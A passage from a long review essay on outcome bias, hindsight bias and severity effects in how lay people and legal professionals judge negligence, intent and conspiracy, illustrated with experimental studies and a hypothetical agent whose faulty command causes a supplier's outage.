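Participants gave Garmess 2.0 points more punishment when he killed the boyfriend. Perceived negligence accounted for about 1.7 points of that difference, and perceived intent to kill for only 0.02. Blame rose by 1.1 points, and the increase in perceived negligence more than accounted for it. Among participants who thought Garmess equally negligent, those who read about the boyfriend blamed him slightly less. Perceived negligence also accounted for most of the increase in judgments of wrongness.

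A second experiment, with 241 participants, sharpened the contrasts. The burglar now escaped unharmed, while the boyfriend still died. In a new version, Garmess was unarmed and only called out, which startled the man on the stairs. Participants rated the unarmed Garmess 1.3 out of 10 for negligence, against 5.1 with the bat and 7.0 with the gun. The boyfriend's death raised judgments of negligence, blame, wrongness and punishment when Garmess carried a weapon, but made no significant difference to any of them when he was unarmed. Most participants punished Garmess substantially only if they thought he had been careless and someone had died.

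A bad outcome therefore seems to make an actor look more careless when his conduct is already open to criticism. The same could happen with the faulty command. If the agent checked the supplier's notices and kept a record, a day-long outage might do little harm to its reputation for care. Without a record, observers would have to guess what it had checked, and a day-long outage would probably lead them to a less favourable guess than a one-minute outage would.

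Researchers still disagree about whether observers judge Garmess negligent before or after they blame him. According to Alicke's culpable control model, observers blame him first and then call him negligent to justify the blame. Nobes and colleagues reply that changing his weapon, and therefore how careless he was, also changed how much observers blamed him. This shows that negligence can affect blame, but it doesn't rule out that blame also affects ratings of negligence.

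Young, Nichols and Saxe (2010), in *Investigating the neural and cognitive basis of moral luck*, looked at the actor's beliefs instead. In stories like Kneer and Machery's, when the child drowns, the outcome is bad and the mother's belief that he would stay by the tub is also false. The researchers separated the two and found that moral judgments depended more on whether the belief was false than on whether the outcome was bad. Participants considered false beliefs less justified and blamed the actor for holding them. This fits the flood experiments, where blame depended on whether Ms. Russel had good reasons for her belief. But a well-founded belief can be false, so an observer who thinks a belief was careless merely because it proved wrong is making a closely related mistake.

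### Lawyers judging a bankruptcy

Earlier research is mixed on whether professional training helps judges set outcomes aside. In one study, judges ignored what a police search had found when they decided whether there had been grounds for it, but in others outcomes swayed them. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) tested people who investigate failed companies for a living, mostly insolvency lawyers and other specialists, with only a few judges. They recruited 1,729 participants for two studies and analysed the answers of 1,469, after excluding those who had spent too little time reading the case.

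The case described a new chief executive with a risky plan to save a listed company. One group learned nothing about the result. Another read that the company went bankrupt, its staff lost their jobs and several suppliers failed. The researchers asked this second group to ignore the bankruptcy and estimate how likely it had been when the executive presented his plan.

In the first study, the average estimate was 48% without the outcome and 52% with it. The professionals' opinion of the plan shifted further, from 4.8 to 6.2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 11 (worst). They also held the executive slightly more legally responsible with the outcome than without it (from 2.4 to 2.8 out of 7).

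The second study offered three possible endings whose probabilities had to add up to 100%. Knowing about the bankruptcy raised its estimated likelihood from 34% to 42%, and knowing about a successful rescue raised the estimate for success from 24% to 31%. The bankruptcy again made the plan look worse, but this time it did not affect judgments of legal responsibility. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that participants who did not know the result had to imagine the bankruptcy before they could answer the question about responsibility, so both groups were thinking of much the same outcome. The researchers had also changed the questions on responsibility and dropped the one about negligence. Either change could explain why the effect disappeared.

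Participants who believed more strongly in free will generally showed a larger hindsight bias after a bankruptcy, but not after a rescue. The researchers take this as a sign that a wish to blame and punish contributes to the bias, because people who believe in free will tend to have harsher attitudes to punishment. They did not directly measure the wish to punish.

American law already makes some allowance for hindsight in such cases. The business judgment rule limits directors' liability for decisions that turned out badly, partly because courts recognise that a reasoned decision can look like a wild guess years later.

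### Whether the shift is an error

Most researchers assume that a higher estimate after the event is a mistake. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Whether an actor was negligent depends on how probable the harm was, given the information the actor had or should have had at the time.
2. The outcome was not part of that information.
3. So the probability that matters is the same whether or not harm followed.
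4. Two groups of observers read the same account of the actor's situation, and only the ending differs.
5. The group that reads about harm gives a higher probability.
6. So at least one group is wrong, presumably the one that knew about the harm.

Most people evidently don't think that an outcome changes how probable it was. Kneer and Skoczeń tested this by showing 84 participants both endings of the flood story, and about 80% gave the two farmers the same likelihood of a flood, to within five points out of 100. This result counts against rejecting the third step on the grounds that, in ordinary usage, an event counts as likelier because it happened.

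The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a better objection in *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019). He accepts that the probability is fixed but argues that an observer's estimate of it should not be. Observers seldom know exactly what evidence was available beforehand, and they can't be certain that they weighed it correctly. The event itself is evidence on both points. If an observer misjudged the chance of a flood, the fact that it flooded suggests that the estimate was too low.

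The outage can illustrate both the error and Hedden's reply. Suppose the command is certain to stop the supplier's main server, and the service stays down for a day only if the standby server fails to start. The supplier has published a 2% failure rate for the standby. The probability of a day-long outage was 2% given what the agent knew, but 100% given the investigator's later knowledge that the standby was already broken. Only the 2% bears on whether the agent was careless. An investigator who settles on 30% has counted some of her own knowledge as the agent's.

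Now suppose the supplier has published only a long, hard-to-interpret maintenance log, which the agent had read. The investigator thinks the log supports a failure rate of either 2% or 20%, and finds the two equally plausible, so her best estimate is the average, 11%. A day-long outage is ten times as probable at a rate of 20% as at 2%, so once she learns of the outage she should favour 20% by ten to one, and her estimate rises to about 18%. If the standby server had started, her estimate would have fallen to about 10%. Two investigators who learned of different outcomes could therefore report 18% and 10% without either making a mistake.

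If an observer's estimate averages *m* before learning the outcome, with a standard deviation of *s*, it should rise to *m* + *s*²/*m* after learning that the event happened. For Fischhoff's students to move reasonably from 34% to 57%, they would have needed a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points. That is a lot of doubt, but perhaps not too much for people judging a war they had never heard of.

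Hedden's argument also weakens Kneer and Skoczeń's evidence that the shift is an error. On his view too, someone who sees both farmers should give them the same probability, because they know the farmers had the same information. Hedden would also predict the expert's effect, since people who already know that the risk was 5% learn nothing about it from a flood.

His defence does not, however, apply to Fischhoff's second experiment, which asked participants what they would have said without knowing the ending, or to the insolvency professionals, who were told to ignore the bankruptcy. Both groups were supposed to leave out even sensible inferences from the outcome. The defence also doesn't apply when the observer knows the odds, as with the surgical risk in Baron and Hershey's bypass case. And an observer who rightly concludes that a risk was higher than she had thought still has to ask whether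 the actor could have known that. If the supplier had kept its maintenance log private, the investigator could learn from the outage that standby servers fail more often than she had believed, but the outage would not make the agent negligent.

### Short of intent

Hindsight can make an accident look negligent. It can also contribute to a judgment of recklessness, if the observer infers that the actor must have noticed such an obvious risk. But it does not by itself lead to the conclusion that the actor wanted the harm. An investigator who raises her estimate of the probability of harm from 11% to 18% has learned something about how careful the agent should have been, but nothing about its aim. A gunman who fires from a distance that gives him a 2% chance of hitting his target still intends to kill. Ms. Russel would not have intended the flood even if its probability had been 50%.

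The experiments fit this. In Kneer and Skoczeń's work, the outcome affected negligence more than recklessness, and in the speeding story it did not affect recklessness at all. In both of Nobes and colleagues' experiments, intention accounted for almost none of the outcome's effect.

Hindsight could still influence judgments of intent indirectly. An observer who feels in hindsight that the harm was inevitable may conclude that the actor knew it would happen, and many people consider knowingly caused harm intentional. But that would take a far larger shift than these experiments found. Even in hindsight, the professionals on average judged the bankruptcy about as likely as not in the first study and less likely than not in the second.

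## Known side effects and the judgment of intent

Most of the actors in the experiments described so far did not expect the harm they caused, and observers who learned of it judged them more careless but hardly more malicious. Research on whether people see worse harm as more intentional has mostly used actors who are told about the harm in advance and go ahead for another reason. This research grew out of a story about a company chairman that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003.

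### The chairman

In Knobe's story, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. Other participants read the same story, except that the programme will help the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

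Of the participants who read the first version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. This difference is called the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect. The chairman foresaw the environmental result in both versions and wanted it in neither. If "intentionally" means that the actor foresaw a result and wanted it, as in most legal and philosophical writing, he neither harmed nor helped the environment intentionally. Many ordinary speakers seem to treat foresight as enough when the side effect is bad but not when it is good.

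Researchers have found the effect in several cultures and in children as well as adults. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany to estimate its size more precisely, and again found a difference between the versions. The asymmetry also appears in judgments of other mental states. Participants are more likely to say that the chairman desired the harm than that he desired the benefit, and more likely to say that he *knew* he would harm the environment than that he knew he would help it. But the vice-president tells him what will happen in both versions, so the difference in participants' answers can't reflect a difference in what he knew. Their answers about intent may need to be interpreted with the same caution.

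The chairman's attitude also affects these judgments. *Making sense of business failure* (Strohmaier, 2020), a doctoral dissertation from Leiden, reviews many variations on the story. When the chairman regrets harming the environment, only 40% of participants say he harmed it intentionally. When he cares a lot about the environment, 55% say he helped it intentionally, and 80% say so of a very altruistic executive who stands to gain nothing. Participants therefore consider what the actor wanted, even though they don't require him to want a harm before they call it intentional.

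### Judges and the same question

Lay people might misuse the word "intentionally", which the law defines more carefully. To test this, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, gave the chairman story to 36 professional judges in France, where professionals rather than juries decide nearly all criminal trials. The judges had an average of 17 years' experience. Each read both versions in random order, and 86% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 11% said he helped it intentionally. Their average agreement that he acted intentionally was 5.67 out of 7 for the harm and 2.56 for the benefit. The gap was smaller in a separate group of 59 French lawyers, of whom 59% called the harm intentional and 21% called the benefit intentional.

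Of the judges who read both versions, 78% answered the two questions differently, although they could easily have noticed that the chairman's state of mind was the same in both. In the drowning story, by contrast, most people who saw both endings blamed the two mothers equally. Many people give up a judgment that depends on luck when they compare the cases, but most of the judges didn't give up this one. They may have thought that the difference was correct.

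German criminal law recognises forms of intent in which the actor foresees a harmful side effect without desiring it. A German lawyer who says that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally may therefore be applying the law accurately. The lawyer has no legal reason to ask whether a benefit was intentional, because helping the environment is not a crime. Under the *Model Penal Code*, calling the harm intentional would confuse knowledge with purpose.

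### From bad to worse

Knobe compared a good side effect with a bad one, but Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde saw that these may be only two points on a continuous scale. If judgments of intent rise steadily as a side effect gets worse, the chairman case is one instance of a broader severity effect. According to García Olier (2019), in *Criminal justice administration and biased mens rea assessments*, the worse the harm, the more likely observers are to treat foreseeing it as enough for intent.

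An effect of severity would be much harder to defend than the Knobe effect. A lawyer could accept a rule that foreseen harm counts as intentional and foreseen benefit does not. But Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde point out that if severity also matters, whether someone broke a vase intentionally depends partly on what the vase was worth. To accommodate this, the law would have to specify for each crime how much harm turns foresight into intent.

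Another 32 French judges took part in a test of the idea. The mayor of a small beach town hears from his adviser that a new highway connection would make traffic much more efficient but affect the environment. In the mild version, construction will disturb the area's animals for a while, then everything will go back to normal. In the severe version, the animals will die and things will not go back to normal. The mayor says he doesn't care at all about the environment, and the town builds the road, with exactly the predicted results.

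Each judge read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment. The average was 3.33 for the mild harm and 5.18 for the severe harm, a difference of 1.06 standard deviations, which is large by convention. Blame rose by a similar amount, from 3.53 to 5.59. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde thought this fitted Alicke's model, in which a wish to blame the mayor would raise judgments of his intent.

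They also used the result to argue against a popular explanation of the Knobe effect, which is that people call the chairman's harm intentional because he broke a norm. The mayor breaks the same norm, roughly "do not harm the environment", in both versions, yet the ratings differ. This argument works only if people treat a norm as either broken or kept. Someone who thinks killing animals breaks the norm more seriously than disturbing them could accept the explanation and still expect the ratings to differ.

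Other variations on Knobe's story suggest that the badness of the outcome can't be the whole explanation for the Knobe effect. In one, a chief executive in Nazi Germany makes a change that will increase profits and also violate a law for identifying people by race. He doesn't care about the law. Most readers presumably think it good that he violated it, yet 81% said he did so intentionally. When the change instead fulfilled the law's requirements, only 30% said he fulfilled them intentionally. In another story, a company president approves a plan that will increase sales in Massachusetts and reduce them by a little less in New Jersey. The plan was not immoral and she expected the company to gain overall, but 75% said she reduced sales in New Jersey intentionally. If these judgments depended only on how bad the outcome was, we would expect low ratings for both the violation and the lost sales.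 Severity might still affect judgments about harmful outcomes.

### Whether the mild harm was harm

Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, doubted that the judges had seen any harm in the mild version, since the animals suffer only a passing disturbance. A judge who thinks the environment came to no harm must disagree that the mayor harmed it intentionally, whatever she thinks of his intentions. If the judges saw none, the experiment compared harm with no harm, and the supposed severity effect would be another instance of the Knobe effect.

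Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde's account predicts that ratings of intent keep rising as harm gets worse, while Prochownik and colleagues' account predicts that ratings jump once people see any harm and then stay level. The beach-town result fits both accounts, provided that enough judges saw no harm in a few disturbed animals.

Prochownik and colleagues first repeated the experiment in German with 80 advanced law students and 80 lay people. The lay people's average rating of intent rose from 4.48 to 6.00, a difference of 0.98 standard deviations, nearly as large as among the French judges. The law students' average rose from 4.20 to 4.95, or 0.40 standard deviations. This difference was significant at the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test, which counts a difference in the predicted direction alone (p = .039, against .078 on a two-tailed test).

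The researchers asked participants who had disagreed with the statement about intent to choose a reason. Five law students, all of whom had read the mild version, chose "the environment was not harmed at all." Without those five, the students' averages were 4.50 and 4.95, and the difference was no longer significant.

This supports the no-harm explanation less than it seems to. Only participants who gave a rating of 3 or lower saw the follow-up question, so the exclusion could remove only low ratings. In practice it removed them only from the mild version, which was bound to narrow the gap. The explanation also accounts for little of the lay people's result. Only one of them gave that reason for a low rating, and leaving that person out made no difference to their gap, which was more than twice as large as the students'. In a separate question, 10% of the lay people who read the mild version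 said that the construction had not harmed the environment, which is too few to explain a gap of a point and a half. Others may have thought the harm too slight to count, but the experiment gives no direct evidence of that.

### Serious harm and more serious harm

For their second experiment, Prochownik and colleagues wrote four new stories in which both versions involved clear harm. In one, a chief physician decides to test a new medication, and as a side effect patients lose either 10% of their hearing or all of it. In a revised highway story, pollution from the construction either damages some animals' health or kills some of them. The 394 participants, 194 law students and 200 lay people, read all four stories in either the milder or the more severe versions. The researchers told them to imagine they were judges deciding the cases.

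Neither group gave significantly higher ratings of intent to the more severe versions, and severity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either. Samples of this size would usually be large enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in each group. An effect as large as the one in the beach town would very likely have been detected.

One weakness of the experiment, which Prochownik and colleagues acknowledged, is that participants saw little difference in harm between the milder and more severe versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the law students rated the milder harms at 5.4 on average and the more severe ones at 5.7, and the lay people rated them at 5.5 and 6.0. The law students even rated the milder version of the highway story as more harmful than the severe one. A story about data had the widest gap (5.25 against 5.92 among law students), but when the researchers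 analyzed it separately, they still found that severity had no effect on judgments of intent.

The ratings were also high in both versions. Losing a tenth of one's hearing because a physician wanted to test a drug is a serious injury, so the experiment compared serious harm with slightly more serious harm. Ratings of intent could rise as harm goes from trifling to serious and then level off, in which case there would be no difference to find in this experiment. That would also fit the lay people's answers about the beach town, where the mild version involved very little harm. Severity raised blame significantly in the first experiment but not in the second, so the versions in the second may have been too similar in severity to change judgments of intent.

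In a follow-up, *How Much Harm Does It Take?*, Prochownik, Feiertag and colleagues (2025) increased the difference in perceived harm between the versions and again found no severity effect in either legal experts or lay people. This answers much of the objection to the 2020 experiment, but leaves open what happens when a harm is real but trivial.

Tobia (2024), in *Legal concepts and legal expertise*, compared 131 American judges, 237 law students, 195 students of other subjects and 211 people recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Severity made no difference to the judges, whose average ratings were 3.38 for moderate harm and 3.26 for severe harm, or to the law students (4.22 and 4.19), and no significant difference to the other students (4.69 and 4.80). The online participants' ratings, however, rose from 4.61 to 5.45, just under half a standard deviation.

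Tobia asked participants to judge in either an ordinary context or a legal one, and those with legal training gave lower ratings in the legal context. Judges' ratings averaged 3.69 in the ordinary context and 3.05 in the legal one, and law students' ratings also fell. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde had wondered whether judges use "intentionally" differently when they imagine themselves in court. It seems that they do, so their answers to a questionnaire may not predict their verdicts very well. Tobia also argues that finding judges insensitive to severity wouldn't settle whether the law ought to be, because what the legal concept is and what it should be are separate questions.

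### Losses that nobody could foresee

In the beach town case, the adviser tells the mayor how bad the harm will be. The actor in the experiments in Strohmaier's dissertation, which he ran with Kneer, knows that he may do harm but can't tell how much.

His story concerns Devin, the director of a suitcase manufacturer that is running out of money. If he tells his suppliers, they may stop delivering and put the company out of business. If he says nothing and places new orders, he can try to rescue it, but the suppliers may never get paid. His adviser warns him about the legal risk. He places the orders, the company fails, and the suppliers lose their money. In the moderate version, the suppliers are financially sound and can easily absorb the loss. In the severe version, the suppliers have troubles of their own, many go out of business, and many of their employees lose their jobs. Participants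 were told that neither Devin nor his adviser could have foreseen how badly the suppliers would be harmed.

Strohmaier also varied Devin's moral character. In one version he helps to set up and run animal shelters, and in another he uses his influence to block them. Strohmaier expected people to match their judgments of Devin's mental state to the blame they thought someone like him deserved. Across five experiments, 1,446 participants rated how far he had acted intentionally, knowingly, recklessly and, in four of the experiments, negligently.

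Character affected judgments of intent in every experiment. In the fourth, the bad Devin got an average rating of 4.45 for intentionally damaging the suppliers, and the good Devin got 2.86. Among the insolvency professionals in the fifth, the figures were 3.46 and 2.24. Strohmaier treats this as a bias caused by irrelevant information. The animal shelters are irrelevant, but the two Devins also had different attitudes to the suppliers. The good one placed the orders reluctantly, while the bad one felt no remorse because he didn't care about the suppliers. Whether someone minds a harm has some bearing on whether he wanted it, so part of the difference may be reasonable.

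Severity had much less influence. It did not significantly change ratings of intent in the first three experiments, with 739 Dutch and American lay people. In the third, where Strohmaier had made the severe ending even worse, severity slightly raised ratings of knowledge and recklessness. In the fourth, with 306 American lay people, it raised ratings of intent from 3.28 to 4.00 but not those of knowledge or recklessness. The fifth used the same story with 401 professionals, and their average rating of intent was 2.85 for both endings.

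Across the five experiments, severity significantly affected three of nineteen ratings of Devin's state of mind, when chance alone would produce about one. The three effects don't form a pattern either, since the rating affected in the fourth experiment was unaffected in the third. Severity may have a small effect on lay people, but these results don't establish it.

The story's failure was not due to a lack of contrast between its endings. Participants in the first experiment later saw both endings and rated the moderate one 3.9 and the severe one 5.8 on a 7-point scale of badness. The gap was much wider than in Prochownik and colleagues' 2020 stories, although people probably exaggerate a difference when they rate two things together. Strohmaier suggests that people may care less about bankrupt businesses than about the environment, and that a more emotional outcome might have more effect.

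### Weighing the studies

The table gives average ratings of intent on a scale from 1 to 7, where the researchers reported separate averages. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference on a two-tailed test.

| Study | Participants | Milder harm | Worse harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, beach town | 32 French judges | 3.33 | 5.18* |
| Prochownik and colleagues, beach town | 80 law students | 4.20 | 4.95 |
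| Prochownik and colleagues, beach town | 80 lay people | 4.48 | 6.00* |
| Prochownik and colleagues, new stories | 194 law students | No significant difference | |
| Prochownik and colleagues, new stories | 200 lay people | No significant difference | |
| *How Much Harm Does It Take?* | Legal experts and lay people | No significant difference | |
| Tobia | 131 American judges | 3.38 | 3.26 |
| Tobia | 237 law students | 4.22 | 4.19 |
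| Tobia | 195 other students | 4.69 | 4.80 |
| Tobia | 211 online participants | 4.61 | 5.45* |
| Strohmaier, experiments 1 to 3 | 739 lay people | No significant difference | |
| Strohmaier, experiment 4 | 306 lay people | 3.28 | 4.00* |
| Strohmaier, experiment 5 | 401 insolvency professionals | 2.85 | 2.85 |

The largest effect comes from the smallest study, by Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde. With about 16 judges per version, a difference has to reach roughly 0.7 standard deviations to be significant. A study of that size will either miss a moderate effect or, if it detects one, exaggerate it. The 95% confidence interval for their difference ran from 0.58 to 3.11 points, so even on their own data the true effect might be modest. About a third of the judges they contacted replied, and those who answer an unpaid questionnaire may not be typical.

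Nearly all later results from people with legal training show no clear effect of severity. Tobia's data from 131 judges are compatible with a rise of at most about 0.6 points, and Strohmaier's data from 401 professionals with a rise of at most about a third of a point. The stories differ, so none of these experiments shows that the original judges' answers were due to chance. Together, though, they make it unlikely that severity alone has a large effect on how legal professionals judge intent.

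The evidence on lay people is less clear. The effect was strong in the beach town but less than half as large among Tobia's online participants and in one of Strohmaier's experiments. It did not appear in Strohmaier's other three experiments with lay people, among Tobia's non-law students, among the 200 lay people who read about undoubted harms in 2020, or in the 2025 follow-up.

This record is consistent with a small effect that depends on the story, or with an effect that appears only when harm goes from trivial to serious.

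A larger study by Kneer, Ivar Hannikainen and fifteen others, including Tobia and Strohmaier, might settle the matter. It covers severity and judgments of intent and knowledge among lay people and legal experts across cultures, but it does not seem to have been published. Tobia listed it as an unpublished manuscript in 2024, and *How Much Harm Does It Take?* listed it as in preparation in 2025. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde also mentioned unpublished data of Kneer's in which severity affected lay judgments of intent, knowledge and recklessness, so some of the evidence for the effect cannot yet be checked.

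### What the mayor knew

Even the clearest positive result, from the beach town case, does not isolate the effect of the outcome. The mayor approves the road after hearing either that the animals will be disturbed or that they will die, so the two versions differ in both the harm that occurs and the harm he knowingly accepts. A mayor who disregards the death of animals may seem a worse person than one who disregards a temporary disturbance, and Strohmaier suggests that this could explain the judges' ratings.

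Part of that inference is sound, because going ahead despite worse harm is better evidence of indifference. Suppose the mayor will build the road whenever its value to him exceeds the harm multiplied by his concern for each unit of harm. If the road is worth 100 to him, building it shows that his concern is below 100 when the harm is 1, and below 2 when the harm is 50. He says in both versions that he doesn't care at all, but people say such things loosely about minor harms, so the severe version gives more reason to believe him.

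The mayor is indifferent to the harm but does not want it, since the road would serve his purpose just as well if every animal survived. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, in both versions he harms the environment knowingly but not purposely. A participant who gives a higher rating in the severe version may be using the only scale available to express the reasonable view that this mayor's decision was worse.

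In the story of the faulty command, by contrast, the length of the outage depended on a broken standby server the agent didn't know about. An experiment on that case would have to give every participant the same forecast and vary only what happened afterwards.

Strohmaier's experiments come closest to a pure accident, because Devin did not know how large the suppliers' losses would be. Severity also influenced judgments of intent least consistently in these experiments. But Devin had heard a warning and taken a risk with other people's money, so even his case is not a pure accident. Participants also read what he had been told and how likely he thought failure was, whereas an investigator of a real outage often has to infer what the actor knew from the damage and whatever records survive.

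## Severe events of unclear cause

The people who judged Devin knew at least that he had placed the orders, and readers of the beach-town story knew exactly what the mayor had done and expected. The supplier in the story of the faulty command has a harder task. Until an engineer finds something in the logs, it may know only that its booking system has stopped. A disk may have failed, a customer's software may have malfunctioned, or someone may have attacked the system. To study such judgments, researchers describe an event, vary how severe its consequences are, and ask participants what or who caused it.

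### Plots and lone gunmen

The earliest of these experiments concerned assassinations. McCauley and Jacques (1979), in *The Popularity of Conspiracy Theories of Presidential Assassination*, found that people were more inclined to suspect a conspiracy when a president died than when the attempt failed. Leman and Cinnirella (2007), in *A major event has a major cause*, had 64 participants each read one of four versions of a story about an attack on a fictional president, then rate how likely eight statements about it were to be true. Those who read that the president died were more likely to endorse a conspiracy, regardless of how strongly they believed in real-world conspiracy theories.

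A successful assassination is more severe than a failed one, but it may also be better evidence of a plot. If a group of plotters is more likely to kill its target than a lone gunman is, then a president's death does make a plot more probable. McCauley and Jacques suggested that people reason this way, and if so, they may not be making a mistake. To show that severity biases judgment, an experimenter needs to vary a consequence that the cause of the event could not have influenced.

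### The crashed computer

LeBoeuf and Norton looked for such consequences in *Consequence-Cause Matching* (2010), a draft of an article that appeared in 2012. In their main story, a student named Adam loses a major paper when his computer crashes the day before the paper is due. In one version, his professor gives him an extension, and he rewrites the paper, graduates and starts his new job. In the other, the professor refuses, and Adam fails the course, graduates late and loses the job. Participants then chose which was more likely to have caused the crash, a virus from a hacker whose admitted goal was to wipe people's hard drives everywhere or a cooling fan that the manufacturer had installed incorrectly.

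Of those who read that Adam lost the job, 73% chose the hacker's virus as the cause of the crash, compared with 56% of those who read that he kept it. The crash was the same in both versions, and only the professor's decision determined whether Adam kept the job. If anything, his losing the job was evidence against the virus, because the professor might well have been more lenient if a virus was hitting computers worldwide and other students had the same excuse.

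LeBoeuf and Norton found similar shifts in other stories:

| Choice | After the worse consequence | After the milder one | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker's virus, not a badly fitted fan, crashed the computer | 73% | 56% | 129 |
| A conspiracy, not a lone gunman, killed the president of a small country | 76% | 54% | 74 |
| A conspiracy killed John F. Kennedy | 75% | 64% | 224 |
| A new bear, not a new rabbit, brought a disease to the zoo | 36% | 20% | 130 |

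In the story of the small country, a British newspaper criticises the dead president, which leads to terrorist attacks on Britain. The British prime minister then responds either peacefully, which ends the attacks, or aggressively, which starts a world war. The severity of the consequences therefore depends on a foreign politician's decision, made after the president's death. In the Kennedy version, participants read either that his death prolonged the Vietnam War and caused 40,000 more American deaths, or that it did not affect the war and those Americans would have died anyway.

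Only the computer story contrasts a deliberate act with an accident. In both explanations of each assassination, somebody meant to kill the president, so severity affected how many people participants thought were involved rather than whether they thought the killing was deliberate. In the zoo story, nobody meant to cause the deaths. All the mammals caught the disease, and the number that died depended on how quickly the keepers acted. Participants apparently found a large animal a better explanation for a large number of deaths.

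This makes the computer story harder to interpret. The virus was more malicious than the fan, but it was also a more severe problem in the eyes of 72% of the 199 students in a pretest. Participants who read about the lost job may have wanted a cause as large as its effect, not necessarily a culprit. Malice could still have added to the effect, because people also seem to match bad outcomes with bad causes and good outcomes with good ones. In another of LeBoeuf and Norton's stories, tested with only 40 participants, a man arrives late for work after quarrelling with his wife and then stopping to buy her flowers. Of the participants who read that his boss fired him, 75% blamed the quarrel for his lateness, compared with 40% of those who read that his meeting had been postponed and he went on to earn a promotion.

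*Balancing Causes and Consequences* (2010) reports an experiment in which participants read about an airline accident or an outbreak of illness, in a more or less serious version, and judged four possible causes. For the airline accident, the two large causes were a terrorist bomb and poor maintenance policies, and the two small ones were an electrical malfunction and mislabelled cargo. Participants favoured the large causes more when the event was more serious. A general preference for large causes could explain this result, since it would make both an attack and systemic carelessness seem more likely. To test whether severity favours deliberate acts in particular, researchers would have to compare a small deliberate act, such as tampering with a flatmate's computer, with a large accident, such as a faulty software update that disabled computers worldwide.

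LeBoeuf and Norton's results also call for some caution. In the six comparisons described in this report where they varied the consequence and found the expected shift, the p-values all lie between about .025 and .055. If an effect is real and the samples are large enough to detect it reliably, many p-values should be much smaller. A cluster around .05 can mean that less successful tests went unreported, or that the true effects are smaller than the published ones. Still, all the shifts were in the predicted direction, which counts in favour of some effect.

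### A wish for an orderly world

LeBoeuf and Norton think that people match causes to consequences because they want the world to be predictable. The idea that a badly fitted fan could end someone's career is unsettling, and the loss seems less arbitrary if a hacker planned it. To test this, they asked students to write about a time when life had been either predictable or unpredictable, and then to read about Adam's computer. Among students who wrote about unpredictability, 44% chose the virus when Adam lost the job and 20% when he kept it. Among those who wrote about predictability, the figures were 43% and 41%.

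The difference between the two groups fits the theory, but not in the expected way. If people blame the hacker to restore a sense of order, those who already feel that the world is orderly should blame him less after the severe consequence, but they chose him about as often (43% against 44%). Instead, thinking about predictability doubled the share who chose the virus after the mild consequence. With about 130 participants spread over four groups, this could easily be chance.

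A different intervention did slightly reduce the choice of the virus after a severe consequence. Before reading that Adam lost his job, some students watched a clip from *The Simpsons* in which a character's small actions in the past have enormous effects on the future. Of these students, 44% chose the virus, compared with 59% of those who had watched an unrelated clip, a difference just short of significance. The clip had a clearer effect on how students wanted their university to spend a million-dollar grant. Of those who had watched it, 22% preferred better virus protection to scholarships, compared with 40% of the others. *Balancing Causes and Consequences* reports a stronger result with a story about the assassination of President James Garfield in 1881. Undermining participants' belief that causes match their effects in size reversed their preference for matching causes.

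### The victim's point of view

Van Prooijen and Van Dijk (2014), in *When consequence size predicts belief in conspiracy theories*, found that the effect of an event's severity on conspiracy beliefs can depend on whose perspective people take. They told participants about an opposition leader in an African country who either died in a car crash or survived it. Participants held stronger conspiracy beliefs when he died, but only if they took the perspective of the country's citizens. Three of their other studies, which varied perspective taking or measured people's ability to do it, also linked it to the effect. In the fifth, the participants' own wish to make sense of events accounted for the influence of perspective taking.

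Car crashes are usually accidents, so this story is closer to the supplier's situation than an assassination is. It has the same weakness as the early experiments, because someone who arranges a crash presumably tries to make it fatal, which makes a death some evidence of sabotage. But participants who did not take the citizens' perspective had the same evidence and showed no such effect, so at least part of the shift must come from the observer's involvement. A supplier that has lost a day's business already sees things from the victim's side, so it may be more inclined than an outside investigator to read a long outage as an attack.

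Vonasch, Dore and Felicite (2022), in *The Psychological Origins of Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, varied the size of invented events and of their official causes in two experiments with 577 online participants. People doubted the official cause more when the event was large, but also when the cause was small, and this doubt increased their belief in a conspiracy. If this holds for real events, a supplier would struggle to accept "the standby server had failed overnight" as the explanation for a day-long outage, even if it were true, but would accept it for a one-minute outage.

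### Looking for someone behind it

People tend to suspect that someone is behind a bad event even when no one has suggested a conspiracy. In Morewedge (2009), *Negativity Bias in Attribution of External Agency*, participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. They then guessed whether their partner was a person or a computer, and they more often guessed a person after an unusually mean offer than after an unusually generous one. In later experiments, participants were more likely to think that someone else had influenced a gamble when they lost than when they won, although they knew both results were equally probable. Morewedge compared bad results with good ones, as Knobe did, so the experiments don't show whether a large loss arouses more suspicion than a small one.

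Gray and Wegner (2010) varied severity in *Blaming God for Our Pain*. In their story, the water suddenly rises in a valley where a family is picnicking, and either ruins their lunch or drowns them all. In some versions, a malicious dam worker released the water. People were most inclined to see the event as part of God's plan when the family drowned and the story named no human culprit. Gray and Wegner take this as evidence that people who see a victim look for an agent to hold responsible, and turn to God when they find no human to blame. But people may also speak of "God's plan" to console others after a death, and the phrase implies purpose without malice. It is uncertain how far the result applies to a supplier with a broken booking system, where there are people to suspect.

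### Intention as the default

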